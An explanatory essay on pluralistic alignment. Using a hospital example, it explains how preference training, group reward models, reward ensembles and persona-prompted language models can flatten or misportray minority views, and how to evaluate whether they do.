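These labels came from other reward models and language models, but the hospital could ask its patients whether each option is unacceptable, acceptable or good. It would then learn whether the 40% only prefer to hear first or find the alternative unacceptable.

The split disappears when the developers train the assistant. They choose the probabilities π with which it gives each response so as to maximise

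E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, meaning the assistant's probabilities before this stage of training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the assistant has moved from them, and β is the regularisation strength, which sets the price of moving. The solution is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β).

If the assistant started out giving each answer half the time, its final odds of saying "family first" are 1.5^(1/β) to 1:

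| Regularisation strength β | "Family first" | "Patient first" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

With β at 0.1, a common setting, an answer that 40% of patients want appears in fewer than 2% of conversations. Better data would not help, because the reward model is already accurate.

Setting β to 1 isn't a general solution either, because it gives 60/40 only if the assistant started at 50/50. If the assistant had said "patient first" 80% of the time before training, it would end up saying "family first" 27% of the time with β at 1, and about 94% with β at 0.1. DPO has the same optimum, so the calculation also applies to the training method in *PLURAL*, although a short training run may stop well before reaching that optimum.

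### Separate reward models for separate groups

So far the reward model has been trained only on the minority's comparisons. If the hospital pools everyone's comparisons, the minority's preferences hardly count. Suppose the minority makes up 5% of patients, and 20% of the other patients want the family told first. The pooled share for "family first" is then 22%, and with β at 0.1 the assistant almost never gives that answer.

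*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single reward model learns an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by their share of the data. The paper proves a lower bound on how much worse the resulting assistant serves a group than an assistant trained for that group alone. The bound is larger when the group's preferences are further from everyone else's and when its share of the data is smaller. With two groups, it is 19 times as large for a group with 5% of the data as for one with 95%. The paper calls this an impossibility result because collecting more data in the same proportions would not remove the loss.

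In one experiment with film reviews, most raters preferred positive reviews and a minority preferred short ones. Training on a single reward produced very positive reviews but did not reflect the minority's preference for brevity. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports a similar disadvantage for minority preference groups, also in controlled data, and cautions that this setting limits how far the result generalises.

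Chakraborty and colleagues therefore learn a separate reward model for each group. If the groups are unknown, their algorithm alternates between assigning the data to clusters and refitting a reward model for each cluster. It then trains one assistant for everybody by maximising the reward of whichever group is worst off:

max over π of min over u { E[r_u(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) },

where r_u is the reward model of group u. This follows the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences into one decision.

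The rule protects the minority against other patients, but it can also produce an assistant that rarely gives the answer preferred by 40% of the minority. If the minority would remain the worst-off group even under an assistant trained entirely for it, max-min training produces that assistant, which says "family first" 98% of the time with β at 0.1. This is a success by the method's standard because the group's average reward has gone up.

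In the setting that *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) analyses, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose own reward model would lead the assistant to spread its responses most evenly. Max-min training, which maximises the lowest group's reward, is therefore most likely to select a group whose members disagree, and then to push the assistant towards what most of them prefer.

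The hospital could treat the 60% and the 40% as two groups and use max-min training, which optimises for the least satisfied of the groups the developers define, whatever its size. If both groups feel equally strongly, the assistant would give each group's preferred answer half the time, even if the split were 95/5.

It also requires comparing rewards between groups, which votes alone can't support. Adding the same number to all of a group's rewards doesn't change its predicted votes, but can change which group counts as worst off. Suppose again that 60% of the minority prefer "family first" and 80% of other patients prefer "patient first", and leave out the KL term. If the developers set the reward for each group's less popular answer to zero, the best policy gives the answer "family first" 77% of the time. If they make each group's two rewards average zero, it gives that answer 50% of the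 time. Developers should therefore explain how they set the scale.

Mukherjee and colleagues later repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes and found that max-min training needed a minority share of about 20% to bring the two groups close to parity. With fewer raters, the minority's reward model is too inaccurate. They propose learning a set of common traits from everyone's comparisons, and using each group's own comparisons only to learn how much weight it gives these traits. This raised the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's response, by up to 20%.

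This is a form of partial pooling and has the same weakness. If only members of the minority care whether a relative is in the room, the model can learn little about that trait from the other patients' comparisons. The hospital can reduce the problem by asking more members of the minority, since 5% of the patients can supply half of the data.

Max-min training also has practical problems: *MPO* (2025) mentions unstable training and the resources needed for several reward models. *APPA* (2026), on a related method, points to a way to protect the 40%. It reports the lowest score among groups, using measures such as the Jensen–Shannon and Wasserstein distances, which compare distributions. If the hospital scored its assistant by how closely the assistant's answers matched the 60/40 split, saying "family first" 98% of the time would lower the score. Raising the lowest group's score would then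 no longer mean overriding that group's minority.

### Several perspectives in each group

*Demographic Pluralism* uses no members' answers to build its model. Its inputs are a survey question, a country and public population statistics, and it works as follows:

1. A language model chooses which attributes matter for the question. Age and gender are always included, and it can add education, religion and ethnicity.
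2. The program forms all combinations of the attributes and estimates their sizes by multiplying the population shares. A language model removes implausible combinations.
3. For each remaining subgroup, a language model writes a persona and then several different perspectives that such people might have.
4. From each perspective, a language model predicts how likely each answer is. The program averages these predictions within each subgroup and then across subgroups.

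The output is an estimated share for each answer. The researchers compared these estimates with real survey results for 28,763 pairs of questions and countries, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The estimates were 8.4% to 26.4% closer to the survey results than those of *Modular Pluralism*, which has one small model per community.

A second experiment tested whether a model predicts people's answers better when it gives each subgroup several perspectives instead of one. For countries with data on individual respondents, the average distance fell from 0.314 with one perspective per subgroup to 0.211 with several. Within the subgroups, it fell from 0.381 to 0.267, so the improvement didn't come only from errors in different subgroups cancelling out.

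Where one answer dominated, the averaged predictions were about as concentrated as those of the other methods. On divided questions, averaging spread probability to answers that people had actually given. This suggests that the improvement from averaging more predictions did not come only from spreading probability over more answers, which could have helped because on most of the questions no answer had more than 60% support.

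The evidence for the perspectives themselves is much weaker. When the researchers replaced the model that wrote them with a larger one, the new perspectives were quite different from the old, but the distance on the full set of questions rose only from 0.268 to 0.279. *Demographic Pluralism* takes this as a sign that the structure of the method matters more than the wording. The small change also means that a low overall distance is poor evidence that the imagined people resemble real ones. The larger model did clearly worse on the health and environment questions, where the distance rose from 0.255 to 0.310.

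The program also has no data on how common each perspective is, so it gives every perspective in a subgroup equal weight. If the model writes one perspective from a woman who wants her sons told first and another from a woman who wants to be told first herself, and predicts a firm answer from each, the subgroup will look evenly divided whatever its members think. Wu and Bodhwani warn that under equal weighting, splitting one perspective in two can increase its influence even though nobody's opinion has changed.

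Weighting subgroups equally worked better in the tests than weighting them by population, apparently because the estimates for larger subgroups were less accurate. This is a reason to improve those estimates rather than to give each person in a smaller subgroup more weight. A hospital without a survey might use the method to decide which questions to ask, but *Demographic Pluralism* advises against replacing surveys or consultation with the people concerned with the method's output.

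### Ensembles that need no labels

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) don't use groups at all. They note that raters who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Their method takes comparisons that several people have judged and the share of votes for each response, without needing to know who cast which vote.

The output is an ensemble, a small set of reward models with weights that add up to 1. For any two responses, the total weight of the reward models that prefer the first should equal the share of people who prefer it. Halpern and colleagues call this pairwise calibration and measure the error as

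E[(p̂ − p*)²],

where p̂ is the ensemble's share and p* is the share among people. For the question of whom to tell first, the hospital would need only two reward models, one preferring "family first" with a weight of 0.6 and one preferring "patient first" with a weight of 0.4. The error would be zero. A single reward model that always favours one side can't do better than 0.4², or 0.16.

Each reward model then trains its own version of the assistant. The hospital could show every version's response, let the user pick a version, or draw one at random according to the weights. Heavy training no longer eliminates the 40%, because the weights are applied afterwards. Even if each version gives only the answer its reward model scores highest, the draws still split 60/40.

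To build an ensemble, the researchers fit one reward model to the vote shares, then fit each further model to the remaining error, adjusting the weights each time. This method requires the actual vote shares, but many datasets record only the majority verdict. Suppose random panels of five patients from the minority judged each comparison, and the hospital recorded only each panel's majority verdict. "Family first" would then win 68% of the time instead of 60%.

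On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models had a lower error than any single reward model that always picks a side, and the gains tapered off at around six models. Such a single model is fairly easy to beat, since a Bradley–Terry model can also produce a figure like 60% if developers treat the gap between its scores as a probability. The ensemble's main advantage is that it gives the next stage of training several consistent viewpoints.

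These viewpoints may not belong to anybody. Halpern and colleagues explain that infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same vote shares, so their method can't recover the groups behind the votes. Suppose 60% of the minority want the family told first and 60% want a chaplain present. The share who want both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. An ensemble might include a reward model that favours both, with a weight of 0.6, and fit the votes perfectly even if only 20% of patients hold both views. A developer who named that model "the traditional patient" would be inventing a type of person and making it seem much more common than the combination of views really is.

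### Why to keep the labels for auditing

Suppose that on some questions all members of the minority want one thing and all other patients want the opposite. If members are 5% of the raters, an ensemble that leaves out their view has an error of 0.05², or 0.0025, on those questions, which looks close to perfect. Its error among members alone is 1, the worst possible value.

Developers might even remove the minority's view deliberately. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can drop reward models that disagree unusually often with the population, with a limited loss of calibration. This is meant to exclude extreme views, but the method can't distinguish them from the unusual preferences of a small group.

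The hospital could not discover this without labels. Training without them can still be sensible, because the hospital can record religion only for a separate test. Suppose it asks 300 members and 300 other patients whether the assistant's suggestion suited them, and 40% of members and 20% of the others say no. The 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The test shows that the assistant serves members worse but not why, which the hospital can then ask them.

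An audit should also check the spread of answers within each group, because an assistant that says "family first" to every member would suit most of them. The audit should cover age and language as well as religion. Patients may have good reasons not to want a hospital to record their religion, so answering should be voluntary, and the staff who treat them don't need to see their answers. The audit will detect less if the patients who decline are also the ones the assistant serves worst.

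The methods differ mainly in how much agreement they take for granted:

| Method | Assumption about the group | Data needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One predicted answer per label | One answer is good enough for every member | Members' answers and their group label | Every member gets the average or majority answer |
| A model trained on each group's data | The group has a profile that training can capture | Many answers or comparisons from each group | Models of different groups come out too alike, and nobody checks disagreement inside them |
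| A reward model per group with max-min training | Members share one set of preferences | Comparisons with group labels, or enough data to form clusters | The group's majority overrides its minority, and small groups get inaccurate reward models |
| Several generated perspectives per subgroup | Members differ in ways that a language model can guess | Population statistics, plus survey answers for testing | The model invents the mix of views |
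| An ensemble of reward models without labels | None about groups, but a few consistent viewpoints can reproduce the votes | Several judgments of each comparison | The viewpoints match no real people, and a small group can vanish unnoticed |

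## Using a language model as a stand-in for group members

Nearly all of these methods start from members' answers, which take time and money to collect. The hospital could try to skip this step by giving a language model a persona prompt and asking it a hundred times who should hear a terminal diagnosis first. Lin mentions a company that already advertises user research "without the users".

### How persona answers compare with members' own

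*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared language models' answers with those of 3,200 people in the United States. It covered 16 identities, defined by race, gender, race and gender together, age or disability. For each identity, 100 people who held it answered for themselves, and 100 others answered as they imagined such a person would. Four language models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored) then gave 100 answers per identity when told to speak from the perspective of, say, a Black woman living in America. The answers were free text, which shows reasons and phrasing that a multiple-choice survey would miss.

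The questions covered four reasons a researcher might have for using a persona prompt:

- the answer is valid only because of who gives it ("What is it like to be a woman in American society today?");
- identity is relevant to the answer, as with opinions on immigration or healthcare;
- the task is an annotation that people judge differently, such as whether a message is toxic;
- the researcher wants to cover a wider range of responses.

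The nurse's question belongs with the political opinions, because religion may influence a patient's answer but doesn't make it true.

Wang and colleagues found that the models often misportrayed groups by describing them as outsiders imagine them. For example, when GPT-4 answered the immigration question as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. The study compared the models' answers with members' own answers and with outsiders' imitations of members. It used six measures of similarity and four models, which gave 24 comparisons per identity for each question. When asked what it is like to hold the identity, the models were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the two political questions, they were closer to the imitations in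 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that online text rarely records who wrote it. When a text does name a group, the author may well be an outsider, so a model learns what outsiders say about the group more than what its members say. They suspect that this affects groups that outsiders mention more often than members do. White Americans, for example, seldom mention their own race, and other people often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision. The hospital's minority may have the same problem, because much of the text that mentions both its religion and hospitals probably comes from staff guides to what such families want.

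There are two reasons to interpret these counts cautiously. For many identities, members' and outsiders' answers did not differ significantly, so it may matter little in practice that a model is closer to the outsiders. Some participants also seem to have had a chatbot write their answers. One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 human answers and judged that chatbots had written eight of the outsiders' answers about women but none of the women's own, and six of the outsiders' answers about non-binary people and two of non-binary people's own. The researchers found no reliable way to filter these answers out, so they kept them. Two of the six measures compare each model answer with the most similar human answer, so even a few outsiders' answers written by chatbots could make a model look more like an outsider than it is.

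The annotation tasks showed no misportrayal, but identity made little difference to people's answers or the models' in these tasks, so a model had little opportunity to misportray a group. Wang and colleagues conclude that persona prompts may be acceptable for some annotation work that would be too expensive to do by hand. The result doesn't show that a model can portray a group well when its members answer differently from other people.

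### Why the answers are too alike

All four models also flattened the groups, giving 100 answers that varied less than those of 100 members on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three. The models often described being non-binary in terms of other people ignoring one's pronouns, whereas one non-binary participant said they use both "he" and "they".

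Wang and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a model for producing likely text, which discourages less common answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained perfectly in this way would keep a 60/40 split, as the previous section showed. Later training on human preferences can turn that split into 98/2. *From Fallback to Frontline* compared models before and after this later training and found that it cut the variance of their estimates about tenfold. But preference training may not explain everything either, because Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, whose training data left out moralising replies, also gave less varied answers than people did.

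A common remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. It divides the logarithm of the odds between two words by the temperature T, so odds of 98 to 2 become

(98/2)^(1/T) to 1.

At the default temperature of 1, a model with these odds outputs "family first" 98% of the time. At 1.4 it still gives that answer 94% of the time, and restoring the 60/40 split would take a temperature of nearly 10. When Wang and colleagues set GPT-4's temperature to 1.4, it produced nonsense. Its wording became more varied than people's, but its answers were still less diverse on the other three measures.

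### What the prompt takes for granted

They also object that anyone who prompts a model with only an identity is assuming that identity is what makes the person's answer different, an objection that would apply even if the model's answers were accurate. Lin calls this the identity essentialisation fallacy and lists it among six fallacies in the case for replacing human participants with language models. Another of the six is treating a match between a model's answers and people's answers as an explanation of why people answer as they do.

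Surveys also select people by identity, but a patient selected for her religion can draw on the rest of her life when she answers, including her marriage, her last hospital stay and her opinion of her sons. When a model is given a one-line persona prompt, the only personal detail it has is the religion. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to comment on a friend's social media post, it wrote "Hey sis" and "Oh, honey" when answering as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when answering as a White man, although nothing in the post concerned race or gender.

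Giving the model a name instead of a label helps somewhat. Wang and colleagues tried names that are distinctive in American census data, such as Ebony Washington and Connor Miller. Names usually brought the models' answers for Black men and women closer to those group members gave, though not for Black men with Llama-2, and they helped less for White men and women. But a name can't show that someone has impaired vision or is non-binary, the two identities that the models misportrayed on both kinds of question. A surname is also a poor guide to whether a patient still practises her religion.

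*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* tested wording more thoroughly in 2025, using five open models and 15 combinations of race or ethnicity and gender. It combined three ways of signalling identity with three prompt formats: telling the model "You are a Hispanic woman", telling it to think of a Hispanic woman, or having it continue an interview in which the person has already stated her gender and ethnicity. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media biographies, and answered 100 questions from American opinion surveys. Signalling identity through names and using the interview format each reduced stereotyping and brought survey answers closer to those of real respondents.

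Neither removed the problem. Self-descriptions were least varied for non-binary personas. Up to 10.5% of the self-descriptions and biographies for Hispanic personas were not in English, although the prompts were, compared with at most 0.8% for other racial groups. Larger models weren't reliably better, as the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 simulated the groups best, ahead of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The researchers had no human self-descriptions for comparison, so they counted it against a model if a classifier could easily tell its simulated groups apart. They did this because there is little evidence that race and gender alone distinguish real people's self-descriptions.

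### Answering as a member and predicting what members say

The wording of the question also matters. The hospital can ask a model to answer as a member, or ask it what members would say. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) compared the two wordings using four inkblots and eight abstract artworks, none of which has an agreed meaning. Each respondent gave three objects, three concepts and one feeling that an image brought to mind.

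In one part of the experiment, 300 people answered for themselves. In the other, five further sets of 300 predicted the answers of opposing groups: Republicans and Democrats, men and women, introverts and extroverts, city and country people, and morning and night people. GPT-4o mini and a small Llama 3.2 model did both tasks, using persona prompts for the first. The researchers then had each model guess from the seven associations which of two groups they came from. If the groups' answers don't differ, the guesses should be right about half the time. The ranges cover the five pairs of groups and both guessing models:

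| Respondents | Correct guesses when they answered as themselves or in persona | Correct guesses when they predicted a group's answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 46.0–60.0% | 57.4–79.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.5–82.8% | 71.0–99.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | 55.6–83.6% | 71.5–97.2% |

Members of opposing groups saw much the same things, but people expected them to differ, and the models predicted even greater differences. Part of the exaggeration comes from the instructions, which falsely stated that research had found significant differences between the groups. Zhao and colleagues call the models' predictions "stereotype hallucination" because they resembled neither people's own associations nor those the models gave when assigned a persona.

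Zhao and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a participant's real answers to three images and asked for that person's answers to a fourth. The results were still less varied than people's. In the abstract, the researchers describe this as fine-tuning and claim that the stereotypes persisted. But they only put the answers in the prompt, and they didn't repeat the prediction task, so they didn't test whether the stereotypes persisted. Both models were small by 2026 standards, and inkblots are very different from questions about dying. Still, the hospital should be wary of asking a model how members and other patients would differ, especially on a subject that few members have written about.

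### Simulated Koreans and real ones

Wang and colleagues predicted that newer models would have the same faults if developers trained them in the same way. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested six more recent models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5. They used 640 personas of Korean adults, balanced by sex, age, education and region, each with a written life story. Every persona chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions that real people had answered in national surveys, four about the environment and four about the low birth rate.

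With GPT-6-sol, the main model, the personas' answers differed from the survey's by 29 percentage points on average across demographic groups. All the personas preferred promoting flexible work for parents over raising the limit on parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of the public. 11% of personas preferred tax benefits over cash as financial support for families, compared with 56% of the public.

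The personas were no better at showing how groups differ. When the survey found one group more favourable to a position than another, the personas got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and wrong in 51, with ten ties. Even where the real groups were more than five points apart, the personas were right 14 times and wrong 19 times. They also agreed with one another far more often than real respondents did. On the original questionnaire, two personas of the same sex, age, education and region picked the same first and second choices about 46% of the time, compared with between 4% and 8% for two real respondents.

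More detail about each persona did not solve this. The average gap was 41 points without any persona, 30 with the four demographic facts, and 31 with the full life story. The other five models did about as well, with gaps between 23 and 31 points, and none got the direction of group differences right in most comparisons.

Jang and colleagues also built 498 personas from the records of people surveyed for a 2017 public consultation on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. These records included party affiliation, and the models usually identified which of two groups was more in favour when the real gap exceeded five points. So a model may correctly predict the direction of a familiar political divide, but these models estimated the level of support poorly. Before the consultation, 57% of the real panel members who took a side wanted to resume construction, while the models' estimates ranged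 from 29% to 89%.

This means the hospital can't survey personas instead of patients. A clear majority of a hundred simulated patients may choose the wrong answer, and their agreement would make the result look more certain than a real survey's.

### When a model's estimate beats a few people's answers

The best case for using a model comes from asking it to estimate a group's responses, without giving it a persona. *From Fallback to Frontline*, published in April 2026, asked models what percentage of a group would find an online comment toxic. At least 50 members of the group rated each of the 120 comments, and their average served as the correct answer. For women, a single estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average rating of three to five women. Models also estimated the percentage more accurately than people did, including people who belonged to the group.

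This is less surprising than it sounds, because a few people's opinions are a very poor guide to a percentage. The expected squared error of an average of k estimates is

μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k.

Here μ is the bias, meaning how far the estimates are off on average, V is the variance of a single estimate, and γ is the correlation between the errors of different estimates. If the hospital asks randomly chosen patients for their own preferences, μ and γ are both zero. The error is then V/k, where V is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Taking the square root gives the typical error in the hospital's estimate of the 60% figure:

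| Patients asked | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49 points |
| 3 | 28 points |
| 5 | 22 points |
| 11 | 15 points |
| 100 | 5 points |

A model gives nearly the same estimate every time, so V is small and almost all of its error is bias. If its estimate is always 15 points off, it is more accurate than a survey of ten patients but less accurate than a survey of eleven. Asking the model another thousand times won't reduce that bias. Wang and colleagues warn that answers this easy to collect can also inflate a study's apparent statistical power.

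The same arithmetic explains why models can do well on toxic comments and badly on Korean opinion. An average gap of 29 points is no better than you would get by polling roughly three randomly chosen Koreans from each group. A model can therefore be as accurate as a handful of people and still be nearly useless for planning a ward.

People who estimate their own group's answers tend to generalise from the members they know, who are often alike. If the woman on the hospital's design team guesses how many patients want the family told first, she may be describing only her congregation. A model trained on text from many congregations could estimate this more accurately, provided that such text exists and that members wrote it.

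That condition often fails for small groups. On a second dataset, about the safety of chatbot conversations, the model's error rose steadily as the groups became more specific, and it was generally higher for less common racial groups. People were significantly better than most models at estimating how the ratings of men and non-binary people differed from comment to comment. Letting a model reason before answering could make it less accurate, apparently because it applied a fixed standard of toxicity instead of estimating how many people would call the comment toxic.

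*From Fallback to Frontline* also cautions against extending its results to contested subjects, including cultural values, without new tests. The hospital is dealing with both a contested subject and a religion that makes up 5% of patients, so it can't assume the model's bias is only 15 points. It would have to measure the bias by asking patients, and once it has asked a few dozen chosen at random, it may not need the model.

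The model's estimate can still supplement a small survey. Suppose tests on similar questions show that the model is typically off by 15 percentage points. Of 20 patients the hospital surveyed, 60% want the family told first, while the model's estimate is 80%. Partial pooling gives the patients' answers a weight of 0.0225/(0.0225 + 0.24/20), or 0.65, so the combined estimate is 67%. Here, pooling has moved a correct result towards a stereotype. Pooling would improve estimates on average over many questions, but only if the hospital is right about the model's typical error.

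### Using simulated views to find out who is missing

If the aim is to collect a wide range of views, a model can be useful without accurately estimating what percentage of a group holds each one. Wang and colleagues tested this with three questions, including one about what harm an app for renting other people's personalities might do. They compared demographic personas with personas based on political leaning, personality type, star sign or random facts, such as owning a cat named George. None of the four models needed demographic personas to reach its widest coverage. Random facts usually produced the most varied answers, although one measure was inflated because the models kept mentioning those facts. A developer who only wants variety therefore has little reason to use personas based on race or religion and risk the stereotypes that come with them.

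A variety of views matters most when it reaches people who can act on it. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried out a tool based on GPT-4o at a three-day assembly of 19 students who were drawing up recommendations on making their campus sustainable. The students had volunteered and were already keen on sustainability, and no staff or local residents took part. During a one-hour session, the tool transcribed their small-group discussions and proposed three people whose views were missing, often including a local business owner or a maintenance worker. It then wrote what each might object to and a question they might ask the assembly's expert panel.

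The students agreed strongly that the tool had started discussions about missing perspectives. After reading about a shop owner named Tony, one student remarked that Tony cared about the climate but couldn't afford to act on it. Some groups then asked the panel about costs to small businesses, in words close to the tool's. They left out most of the tool's other questions, which some students found too general or repetitive.

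The study had no control group, so a list of stakeholders or an ordinary role-play might have worked just as well. Fulay and Roy didn't ask any business owners or maintenance workers whether the portraits were fair. One student warned that such a tool could "stifle diverse voices" if organisers used it instead of inviting people, and suggested it list missing points without inventing characters to make them.

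Jang and colleagues reach a similar view after having their personas debate in groups of six. The personas nearly doubled their number of distinct reasons over three rounds, and most gave reasons for both sides. But their final positions were usually about the same whether or not they could see what the others had written, so the debates don't show how real people would change their minds. Jang and colleagues think simulated debates may be more useful for bringing out arguments, though they had no data on the arguments real Koreans would give.

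This use would suit the hospital best. Before the design team meets patients, it could use a model to list objections people might have to its draft advice for nurses. The list might include an objection from a convert whose relatives don't share her faith and who wouldn't want them told first. The team shouldn't conclude that the hospital has any such patients, let alone many, but it can look for one and ask her. It also shouldn't treat the list as complete, since the model is most likely to miss views that members rarely write about.

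### Speaking for someone

A suggestion like this leads to a conversation with a patient, but a stand-in that speaks for the minority replaces that conversation. The evidence is weakest for this use, because members who never take part can't correct a description shaped by outsiders. Wang and colleagues connect this use with a long history of people speaking for others. Caregivers and relatives of autistic people, for example, have often argued for medical treatment, while many autistic people wanted accommodations and less stigma. The risk is greatest when an answer counts only because of who gives it. If the hospital wants to know what it is like to be a patient of this religion on its wards, a model's answer is not evidence, however plausible it sounds.

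Even a careful check of a simulation can leave out the people being simulated. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, added a stereotype detector to a system that simulates people with Down syndrome, then interviewed ten caregivers and professionals about it, but nobody with Down syndrome. Caregivers can spot mistakes that engineers would miss, but like the relatives of autistic people, they may not want the same things as the people they care for.

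Using a model as a stand-in is easier to justify when it represents one person who has told it their views. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent interviewed each participant and then argued for that person's views in a discussion with other agents about how to divide an AI safety budget. All 746 participants also tried joining the discussion themselves and giving their views to a single AI system that decided alone. Most preferred to take part themselves. Participants were less satisfied with the single system than with taking part themselves, and being represented by an agent closed 68% of that gap and 82% of the corresponding gap in perceived fairness.

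These agents work from an interview, so they don't have to rely on a group label, but they can still distort a discussion. In separate tests with simulated people, agents had more influence on the outcome when instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Anthis and colleagues describe the method as a way to amplify people's input, not replace it.

The hospital could use something similar if a patient wants it. At admission, the assistant could ask her whom the doctor should tell first and why, show her a summary to correct, and give the corrected version to the nurse if she later loses consciousness. The assistant could then report that patient's wishes, but it would still have to ask the next patient of the same religion.

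## Testing whether the representation flattens or exaggerates the group

The hospital should test whether the assistant describes the minority fairly before nurses rely on it. The test requires answers from patients whose data the developers did not use, and a precise statement of what the developers claim. Wu and Bodhwani want every such project to state its aim, whose judgments define success, how it sampled those people, how it collected their judgments and the model's answers, and which measure tests the claim.

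How evaluators collect the model's answers can change the result. They can read the probability the model gives to each option, ask the same question a hundred times and count the replies, or ask the model to state a percentage. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating these methods as interchangeable. Nurses will see the assistant's written replies, so the hospital should count those.

If the developers claim only that the assistant covers the range of patients' views, Wu and Bodhwani suggest two fractions:

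Coverage = (views that patients hold and the model lists) / (all views that patients hold),

Validity = (views that patients hold and the model lists) / (all views that the model lists).

Suppose some patients want their family to hear the news first, some want to hear it first themselves, and others want a friend to. The assistant lists the family, the patient and the clergy. Its coverage is two thirds because it lists two of the patients' three views, and its validity is also two thirds because patients hold two of the three views it lists. If we measured only coverage, the assistant could get a perfect score by listing every view anyone could think of. The remaining tests are for claims about how common each view is.

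### Comparing each group with its own members

In Wu and Bodhwani's example of two groups whose answers a model reverses, the distance is zero for the whole population and 0.6 within each group. The errors cancel because the overall share of each answer is a weighted average,

P(y) = Σ w_g P(y | g),

where w_g is group g's share of the population. A small group can be badly wrong even without much cancellation. Suppose members are 5% of patients, and the assistant behaves as if 20% of them, rather than 60%, want the family told first. This moves the overall figure by only 2 points, and an error of 2.1 points the other way among the other patients would hide it completely.

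The evaluator should therefore calculate the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in shares) separately for each group. A bad result is a much larger distance for the minority than for other patients. If the hospital wants a single figure, it has to choose how to average the groups' distances. Weighting by the number of answers favours large groups, while equal weights give a group of 50 people as much influence as one of 5,000. Wu and Bodhwani also suggest reporting the worst group's result, because either average can hide it.

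Survey figures have sampling error. If the hospital asks 50 members, even a model that reproduces the true 60/40 split exactly will differ from the survey by about 5.5 points on average. The hospital should publish a margin of error with every distance and shouldn't treat a 6-point gap as proof of failure.

A small distance can also hide a missing answer. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, people divide 70/20/10 among three answers and the model divides 70/30/0. The distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. A model that divided 70/10/20 would be the same distance away and would still give every answer. The Jensen–Shannon divergence separates the two cases better:

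JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M),

where M is the average of P and Q. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0.057 for the model that drops an answer and 0.025 for the one that keeps all three. Rarer answers hardly affect either measure, so the evaluator should also list every answer that patients gave and the model never did. A model of the Jeddah survey could leave out the answer "a friend" at a cost of only 1.5 points.

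If the assistant takes the patient's religion into account, the hospital should test whether this brings it closer to members' answers. Wu and Bodhwani measure the improvement as

Δ_g = D(P_0, P_H) − D(P_g, P_H),

where P_0 is the model's distribution without the label, P_g is its distribution with the label, P_H is the members' distribution, and D is any of these distances. Suppose the assistant says "family first" 30% of the time without the label and 95% of the time with it. It has moved in the right direction, but from 30 points too low to 35 points too high, so Δ_g is −0.05 and the label has made it worse. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026), persona prompts brought no consistent overall improvement across models. A few questions accounted for the largest changes, and results for small subgroups were unstable. The hospital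 should therefore look at Δ_g question by question, and repeat the test with the label worded differently.

### Whether the answers fit together

A model can match the group's answers to each question and still be wrong about which answers go together. Suppose again that 60% of members want the family told first and 60% want a chaplain present. If these are the same people, the correlation between the two answers is 1. If only 20% of members want both, it is −0.67. The hospital would staff its wards differently in the two cases, but testing one question at a time can't distinguish them.

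Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested whether models reproduce such relations in the World Values Survey. They took ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, and calculated each group's average answer to 175 questions. For every pair of questions, they then calculated the correlation between the averages across the ten groups. This gave one table of correlations for people and one for each method of steering a model. They compared the tables using

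ρ = corr(u_human, u_model),

where u lists all the correlations in a table. A score of 1 means that the same pairs of questions go together among people and in the model, and a score near 0 means that the model's pattern is unrelated to people's.

The researchers compared persona prompts with OpinionGPT, which has a separately trained component for each group, built from posts on Reddit forums where members of that group answer questions. OpinionGPT came closer to people's answers on individual questions for eight of the ten groups. But when the correlations among its answers were compared with those among people's answers, it scored only 0.090, while persona prompts scored 0.158. Two random halves of the survey scored 0.999 against each other, so noise in the human data can't explain the low scores. When the researchers grouped the questions into broad topics, OpinionGPT's score fell to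 −0.018 and the persona prompts' score rose to 0.240.

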